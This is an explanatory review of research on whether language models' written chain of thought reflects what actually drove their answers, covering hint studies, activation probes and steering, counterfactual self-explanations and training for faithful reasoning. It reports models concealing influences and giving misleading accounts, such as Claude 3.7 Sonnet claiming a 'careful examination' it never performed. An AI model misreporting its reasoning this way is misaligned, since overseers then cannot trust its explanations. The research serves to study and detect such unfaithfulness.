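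Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs that included a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those answers, so the low rates in the Anthropic study do not describe reasoning models in general. Model family and training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than model size did.

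How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged sycophancy hints, which attribute an answer to an outside authority such as a professor, 53.9% of the time. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested hints on maths problems and found that models mentioned the hints most often on two of the harder problem sets.

Young also searched the text for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the final answers were too short to mention everything. A keyword search can also pick up cases where a model noticed a hint but did not admit relying on it. Acknowledgements are difficult to count by other methods too. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart,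 and two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance on sycophancy hints.

Hint studies show that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, but they can't show when the model settled on that answer, because a hint could affect the answer before the reasoning begins or partway through it. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

### Reading an answer from the activations

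*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tried to predict a model's answer before it had written a word. The experiment used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them trained as reasoning models, and four tasks with yes-or-no answers:

1. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:".
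2. They let the model write its reasoning and answer.
3. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and no. The difference between the averages gave a direction, w = μ(yes) − μ(no).
4. On 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations at the colon pointed along w, and used this to predict the answer.

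They shuffled the option letters so that w could not simply stand for "A" or "B". They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question answered yes scores higher than a randomly chosen question answered no. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Task | AUC, range across five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, direct and with chain of thought | Accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, direct and with chain of thought |
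|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87% and 88% | 75% and 87% |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 | 90% and 89% | 87% and 86% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | 78% and 89% | 80% and 87% |
| Deducing the order of objects | 0.688 to 0.878 | 65% and 90% | 78% and 89% |

The answer was easiest to predict on anachronisms and acceptability, and hardest on deduction, where chain of thought generally helped most. This makes sense if the model works out the order of the objects as it writes but immediately identifies an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima.

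Chain of thought raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on anachronisms by 12 points, even though the model's answers were almost perfectly predictable before it wrote anything. The worked examples in the prompts probably explain this. The chain-of-thought prompt showed four examples with reasoning, while the direct prompt showed the same examples without it. The model may have learned from the fuller examples how to judge the question, and so reached a better answer before it began its own reasoning. Comparing direct questions with chain of thought can therefore make a gain from the prompt look like a gain from the model's written reasoning.

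### Changing the answer from inside

A probe can predict an answer from something that plays no part in producing it. To test whether the direction w matters, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote, which is known as steering:

- new activation = old activation + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w flipped more answers for every model and task, usually by a wide margin. Strong random pushes also flipped up to about half the answers, as would happen if they reduced the model to guessing.

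The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. In a sports question, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, a false premise that supports the wrong answer. In another case, the model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stall but still concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

Such clean cases were a minority. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers after steering, a judge model classed 47 as confabulation, like the Messi answer, and 40 as non-entailment, like the one about limes. It classed 108 as incoherent, with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and mistakenly judged the other five to be sound.

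The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly changed whether the model wrote "yes" or "no", without changing an earlier decision that then shaped the reasoning. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help to separate these effects, but the researchers left that to future work.

### Decisions in reasoning models

The same method had little success with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. The early answer was easy to read only on anachronisms, with an AUC above 0.9, and steering had a negligible effect on every task. The researchers suggest that such models depend more on what they write.

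*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that as a general rule. The researchers examined whether reasoning models decide to call a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, before they start thinking. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. They did not steer GPT-OSS-20B because its architecture, which routes each token through only part of the network, needs a different technique. The earlier failure may therefore be due more to the steering method than to reasoning models themselves.

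Their probes distinguished the two decisions before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then became almost perfect by the end. The early and final predictions agreed over 80% of the time. Some disagreements will be probe errors, but others may be cases where the reasoning changed the decision.

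With the strongest steering, the decision flipped in these shares of 100 examples per test:

| Model and benchmark | Call removed, thinking | Call added, thinking | Call removed, no thinking | Call added, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% | not available | not available |
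| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% | not available | not available |

Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction flipped no decisions, so a push of similar size was not enough by itself. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that the reasoning often supported the new decision instead of opposing it. In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B writes that it can't play music. With steering, it writes about the same mismatch, then concludes that the right response is to set the volume to 100.

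These interventions, too, continued throughout the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it was thinking, as we would expect if steering works partly through the text and has more chances to act in a longer answer. So the flips show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had finished deciding before it began to write.

Anthropic's circuit tracing examines a single answer more closely. It breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret and traces how each feature influences others. In a case published in 2025, the prompt suggested an answer and the model worked backward from it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cites this as a case where a model took its answer directly from the prompt and not from its written steps. In the shop example, the model would be given £27.50 per visitor, multiply it by 800 to get £22,000 in sales, and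 then present £22,000 ÷ 800 as the way to find £27.50. The arithmetic is correct, but the sales figure came from the answer it is supposed to support. One traced case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### Strong and weak initial beliefs

A model's initial preference for an answer can be strong or barely better than a guess. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the strength of this preference in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the probability that a model gave each option in a direct answer as a sign of its initial belief, B, and measured the strength of that belief by its entropy. Lower entropy means a stronger belief. With two options, an even split has an entropy of 1 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47.

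B could affect chain of thought at two points, as they show by splitting the process into two factors (with Q, R and A as before):

- P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

When Mistral-7B strongly favored one answer to a CommonsenseQA question before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, focused more on the option it ended up supporting, and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the model's original answer.

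That pattern alone could be harmless, since a model may be confident simply because the question is easy and needs little discussion. The cases where the model was confident and wrong are more informative, and chain of thought rarely corrected those errors.

The second factor is the use of the reasoning. To separate it from the first, Wan and colleagues had one model answer with reasoning written by another. They selected questions on which the reader's direct answer differed from the one the reasoning supported, and on which the reasoning contained enough information to answer the question. These are the shares of questions on which the reader adopted the answer that the reasoning supported:

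| Dataset, writer and reader | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B to OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA, OLMo2-7B to Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA, Mistral-7B to OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA, OLMo2-7B to Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The more strongly the reading model held a belief, the less often it followed another model's reasoning against that belief. This isn't always a fault, since the reasoning could be wrong, and a reader with good grounds for confidence should then ignore it. The table doesn't measure whether the reader was right to follow or ignore the reasoning. But it shows that two models can read the same argument and draw different conclusions because of what they already believed.

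### When the written reasoning matters

Reasoning may still change a model's answer even when researchers can predict that answer early. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a fracture before seeing the X-ray may usually be right, but the X-ray can still change the diagnosis. Gemma 2 9B's early activations predicted its answers about sports with an AUC of 0.956, but 52% of the answers in a small test changed when the researchers deleted the reasoning.

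A model can also settle on an answer early and still explain it honestly. If it recognises at once that an iPhone is out of place at Iwo Jima and then writes that iPhones did not exist in 1945, it has probably given its real reason. When the researchers translated w into words, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible" rather than labels such as "yes". Their "pre-committed" answers may often be judgements about the question that the reasoning then puts into words.

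A correct answer can still come with a dishonest explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a competition problem that asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of values for n = 2, and then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. Its answer, n = 1, was right, but its response included no such examination. Thinking models took these shortcuts less often.

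Whether reasoning changes the answer depends heavily on the task. Wan and colleagues compared accuracy with direct answers and with chain of thought, including on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and StrategyQA, which calls for facts that the question doesn't state:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B, direct and with chain of thought | Llama3-8B, direct and with chain of thought | OLMo2-7B, direct and with chain of thought |
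|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 71% and 69% | 71% and 74% | 62% and 77% |
| StrategyQA | 59% and 63% | 64% and 67% | 57% and 61% |
| StrategyQA, with the facts supplied | 73% and 81% | 76% and 82% | 71% and 74% |
| AQuA | 22% and 34% | 29% and 48% | 24% and 53% |

Reasoning helped most on algebra, as it did on the deduction task. It also helped Mistral and Llama more on StrategyQA when the prompt supplied the facts, possibly because they no longer had to recall facts that their initial belief might colour. OLMo gained slightly less with the facts than without them, and it gained a lot on CommonsenseQA, so the type of task isn't the whole explanation. OLMo's initial beliefs were weaker than Mistral's, which left more room for reasoning to change them. These figures are also net, so a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers if about as many became wrong as became right.

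Ordinary chain of thought is therefore a reasonable baseline for problems that a model has to work out, but a poor one for questions on which it already has a firm opinion. Researchers comparing it with necessity-style prompts should first ask each question directly, in a separate conversation, and record how confident the model is. They can then report results separately for strong and weak beliefs. For yes-or-no comparisons, they should also ask the question with the two items swapped.

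With the two films, asking what would have to be true might work better than asking for a yes or no. For *Taal* to be the later film, *Puratchikkaaran* must have come out before it, and so no later than 1999. The model can state that condition without knowing when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, and the user can look up the date. The model could still invent a date, and no study has tested whether the change in wording makes that less likely.

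## Testing whether a stated reason affected the answer

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, which most users don't have. But anyone can change the fact that a model's stated reason refers to, ask again, and see whether the answer changes. The prompt for this test applies the necessity question to the model's own answer by asking what would have to be different for the model to answer otherwise.

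### A rejected loan

Suppose a model rejects a loan application from someone who earns 27,000 a year. When the user asks what would have to be different, the model replies that an income above 30,000 would have changed its decision. The user opens a fresh conversation and submits the same application with an income of 31,000.

If the model approves the changed application, the explanation is valid, which means that the stated change flips the answer. The change must also be minimal, so that no smaller change would flip the answer. To check this, the user can submit the application with an income of 29,000.

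| Decision at 29,000 | Decision at 31,000 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Approve | The explanation is valid, and the decision changes somewhere near 30,000. |
| Approve | Approve | The explanation is valid but not minimal. |
| Reject | Reject | The explanation is not valid. |
| Approve | Reject | The model has no simple income threshold, or its decisions vary by chance. |

Approval at 31,000 shows that a higher income is sufficient if the rest of the application stays the same, but not that it is necessary. The model might also have approved the application at the original income if the applicant had had fewer debts. As in the example of the black bird in the trap, the conclusion depends on which other facts are held fixed.

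Chance can also produce a flip. If a model approves 45% of the time at an income of 27,000 and 55% of the time at 31,000, income barely matters, but a single pair of runs will still show a rejection at 27,000 and an approval at 31,000 about 30% of the time. The user should therefore run each version many times and compare the approval rates.

### Whether the stated change flips the answer

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. One of these, DiscrimEval, contains 70 invented decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The model first answered a question, then rewrote it so that its own answer would change to a given target. Finally, it answered the rewritten version, either in a fresh conversation or with the earlier exchange still in view. These are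 the shares of rewritten questions that produced the target answer:

| Model | Loans and similar decisions, fresh / same conversation | Predicting income from census data, fresh / same conversation | School maths, fresh / same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% / 9% | 6% / 19% | 4% / 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% / 77% | 67% / 99% | 13% / 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% / 73% | 68% / 99% | 6% / 52% |
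| Mistral Small 24B | 84% / 90% | 53% / 99% | 0% / 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% / 67% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84% / 66% | 34% / 50% | 3% / 54% |

(The seventh model, Gemma 2 9B, rarely produced a usable rewrite on these three datasets.)

The maths results show why the retest needs a fresh conversation. Mistral Small never reached the target in a fresh conversation, but reached it 86% of the time when it could see the target. But on the loan-type decisions, seeing the earlier exchange made most models less likely to give the target answer, so the earlier exchange doesn't always make a model more likely to agree with its own explanation.

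The low maths scores are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the test can't separate a failure at arithmetic from a model's failure to understand its own decisions. In one example, a Llama model had to change a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would become 25 instead of 16. It raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then gave 26 as the answer to the new problem. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked.

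Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking the model to first name the reasons for its answer and then change only those. On maths, this raised Mistral Small's score in fresh conversations from 0% to over 70%, but on the loan-type decisions it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 90% to 47%.

### Whether a smaller change would do

An explanation can be valid but useless to the applicant. For example, if the model's output states that an income of a million would have changed the decision, that is probably true.

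Measuring minimality requires knowing the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used small sets of features so that they could ask each model about every combination of values and find that edit. One task was to predict from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000, which gave 1,920 combinations. The others concerned house prices and heart disease.

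They measured how far an explanation overshoots by its excess distance, where x is the original case, x′ is the changed case that the model proposes, and x* is the nearest case on which the model's answer really does change:

- excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

The distance d averages the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range. In the loan example, suppose that only income can vary, from 0 to 100,000, and that the nearest approved income is 31,000. If the model tells an applicant earning 27,000 to earn 60,000, the distance to the model's answer is 0.33 and the distance to the nearest approved income is 0.04, so the excess is 0.29.

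When OpenAI's o3 was not told to keep the change small, it produced valid explanations every time, but overshot by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the range on the three tasks. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

When the seven models were told to make the smallest change that would flip the answer, they often made changes too small to flip it. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid explanations were close to minimal, but across all tasks the models found an exact minimal change only 15% of the time, compared with 3% without the instruction.

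Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable decisions can't explain most of them. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under every wording. Trouble with the distance formula can't explain most of them either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time. None of 30 reasoning samples from a DeepSeek model included an explicit attempt to predict its own answer. The model wrote about the decision as if another system would make it. Telling it to predict its own behavior raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

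These models date from 2025 or earlier. A more recent study of even older models, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to flip their own classifications of film reviews and sentence pairs by making small edits to the text. The models ranged from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and the share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The 2025 tests on income, houses and heart disease found no clear link with general ability, perhaps because they included no very small models.

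The tasks also differ in how much success shows about a model's self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would change almost any reader's judgement, so a model can succeed by understanding reviews without knowing anything particular about itself. Predicting its own income threshold is harder because the model can't work it out from common knowledge.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the models' edits with the passages that people had marked as evidence for the right label. When the prompt asked for a rationale before the edit, the edits fell on those passages more often but changed the model's answer less often. The explanations therefore looked more like human reasons but were a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Necessity-style prompts may have the same problem, because they also ask for reasons that sound right to a person.

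### Predicting answers to related questions

A flipped decision tests only one change, but a good explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do with other applicants. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a test of it for language models in which someone reads a model's explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions.

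The choice of related questions matters because some depend on beliefs that the explanation doesn't state. In an example from that work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader also needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs to predict its answer, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was false.

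Readers can often predict a model's answer without any explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much the explanation adds. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

- normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers correctly predict 75% of answers without the explanation and 83% with it, the normalised gain is 0.08/0.25, or 32%. This means readers make about a third fewer mistakes when they have the explanation.

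The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of related cases that differed in at most two features. Most pairs came from real data on subjects such as heart disease and bank marketing. Five other models acted as readers, and explanations from all 18 models helped them, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar before-and-after comparison that included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

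The average hides some bad failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation left all five readers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle can't account for both choices. (Other failures may only reflect chance, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that varies from run to run.)

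### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

An explanation could help readers predict a model's behaviour simply because it contains sensible reasons that most models would act on. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 family, and by about 2 to 3 percentage points for the other families. A model's own explanations were therefore consistently more useful for prediction, but explanations from models in another family provided most of the same benefit.

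*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested models' self-knowledge on odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function for random numbers. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

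They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions for the model, such as whether renaming the inputs would change its description. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. They excluded edits in between as unclear.

Training on these questions made two Qwen models much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to prompts from a different source. The 2025 study had noted that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation, and this result suggests that such a reward works. But the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same transcripts. Training on open-ended explanations, which users would find more useful, produced explanations that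 helped weak readers but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that either model had privileged access to its own workings.

The two findings may be compatible. In the test with swapped explanations, the outsider had not studied the model it was explaining. If a model has learned that age matters greatly for heart disease, this will tend to shape both its answers and its explanations. Its explanations then have an advantage even if it cannot observe its own reasoning. An outsider trained on the model's behaviour can learn the same tendencies. The two findings also came from different tasks and models, so this reading needs a direct test.

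### Training models to give predictive reasons

If predictability can measure an explanation, it can also serve as a reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this to the chain of thought. With planted hints, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. It also answers the question without the hint.
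2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the version without the hint.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence of the hint, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

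The model may keep deferring to professors as long as its reasoning makes that clear, since it gets no reward for ignoring the hint. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it gave reasons for answering yes, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion, and answered no.

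A model could learn to attribute every answer to a hint, so the score has to penalise false attributions. Hase and Potts used the geometric mean of the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies, which is zero if either share is zero. The main reported gain on hints was 35 points. On one set of sentence pairs, the share of influenced answers that the simulator identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

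Gains on ordinary related questions were much smaller, about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, even that gain came from answers becoming easier to predict without reading the reasoning. There was no gain on a general-knowledge test. Skill at admitting hints didn't transfer to ordinary questions, or vice versa.

Qwen3-235B's score rose much more for hints that recommended an answer (from 34% to 72%) than for hints that argued against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect (from 53% to 57%). Hase and Potts point out that hints of the second kind rely on negation, which earlier research suggested language models handle poorly.

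It is also unclear whether the training uncovers the old reasoning or replaces it. When the trained model argues for yes and then defers to the user, it may be describing what it did before training, or it may have learned a new routine that leads to the same answer. The simulator's prediction would be right in both cases. A new routine would be acceptable to someone who wants to know why the trained model answers as it does, but the stated reasoning would then be no evidence of how the untrained model reached its answers.

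### Changing the reasoning text

Other tests keep the question the same and change the reasoning that comes before the answer. Lanham and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that work, these changes altered the final answer in some cases but not others.

The shop example illustrates four versions of the test. Suppose the model writes that spending per visitor must be 1.10/0.80 = 1.375 times its old level, and answers "a rise of 37.5%".

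| Change to the reasoning | Example | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Ask for the answer at once | The model needed the text, or at least the extra computation while writing it | The model can reach the answer without the text |
| Cut it short | Stop after "sales equal visitors times spending" | The missing steps helped | The model had enough already |
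| Insert an error | Write 1.10/0.80 = 1.25 | The model used the altered step | The model ignored the step, or noticed the error and corrected it |
| Paraphrase it | State the same calculation in other words | The exact wording mattered | The meaning may be enough, or the text may not matter |

An unchanged answer may mean that the stated steps were redundant. A model that immediately spots the iPhone at Iwo Jima can still give its real reason in steps it didn't need. Inserting an error has a similar problem, because a model that catches the mistake will still answer 37.5% even though it has paid close attention to the text.

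A changed answer also has more than one possible explanation. A model used to reasoning at length may do badly without it because the situation is unfamiliar. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length can help separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having more room to compute, though irrelevant text may also confuse the model.

### A model that reasons after being given the answer

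These tests would be easier to trust if researchers knew in advance which reasoning was post hoc. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model to produce it on purpose. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and three puzzles:

- Counting the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate.
- Working out dates.
- Finding the largest connected area in a grid.

They chose these because another small model got at most 18% of the answers right without a chain of thought and over 90% with one.

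For each puzzle, the post-hoc model was trained on 5,000 examples in which the prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning. A comparison model was trained on the same reasoning and answers, but without the answer in the prompt. The two models could therefore write identical text, even though only the comparison model had to solve the puzzle.

The measure that detected the difference compares two probabilities of the model's answer, p with the reasoning and q without it:

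- necessity score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

"Necessity" here means that the model needs its reasoning text to answer, which is different from a necessary condition for a premise. If p is 0.90 and q is 0.20, the score is 0.88, so the reasoning matters a lot. If q is also 0.90, the score is 0. As training went on, the post-hoc model's scores fell relative to the comparison on all three puzzles. Two other measures, based on paraphrasing the reasoning and replacing it with irrelevant text, give no clear prediction for post-hoc reasoning, because either change could leave the answer unchanged if the model already has it.

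The result is weaker evidence than it seems because the correct answer stayed in the post-hoc model's prompt during the test, so the model could still copy it after the researchers removed the reasoning. This is a fair imitation of a prompt that supplies its own conclusion, but it doesn't show that the score would detect a model that had settled on an answer internally. Testing the comparison model with the answer in its prompt would show how much of the difference came from the prompt alone.

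The score can also be misleading when a model's answer has a probability near 1. If p is 0.999 and q is 0.99, the score is 0.82, almost as high as when the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20. Yet in the first case the model would give the same answer nearly every time without its reasoning. Anyone using the score should report both probabilities with it.

A low score doesn't by itself show that reasoning is post-hoc either, since easy questions also produce low scores. The test is most informative on problems the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, so the choice of puzzles was sensible. Many necessity-style prompts have no single correct answer whose probability could rise or fall, so the score would have to be adapted before it could apply to them.

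### A reason that predicts behaviour may still be false

Suppose the loan model passes every test. It rejects applicants who earn less than 30,000, approves those who earn more, and readers can predict its decisions from its explanation. Suppose the explanation also includes the claim that people who earn less than 30,000 default four times as often as others. The tests don't support that claim, because the figure could be invented even if the model uses it. Someone has to check the figure against repayment records.

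A user could still adapt these tests to check whether a model treats its own "necessary" conditions as necessary. Suppose the model said that spending per visitor at the shop must have risen, or that some sales took place without a visit. In a new conversation, the user gives the original figures, adds that the till shows spending per visitor unchanged at £20 and that the shop has no other sales, and asks whether all the figures can be right. They can't, because 800 visitors spending £20 each make £16,000, not £22,000. If the model says they can, it isn't applying the condition it stated earlier.

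If the user instead rules out something that was only a possible explanation, the model should still accept that the figures are possible. For example, if the user adds that the shop launched no premium line, a price rise could still account for the figures. A model that rejects them has treated one possible explanation as a requirement. No study has run this pair of tests on answers to necessity-style prompts, but each test needs only one extra conversation, repeated enough times to rule out chance.
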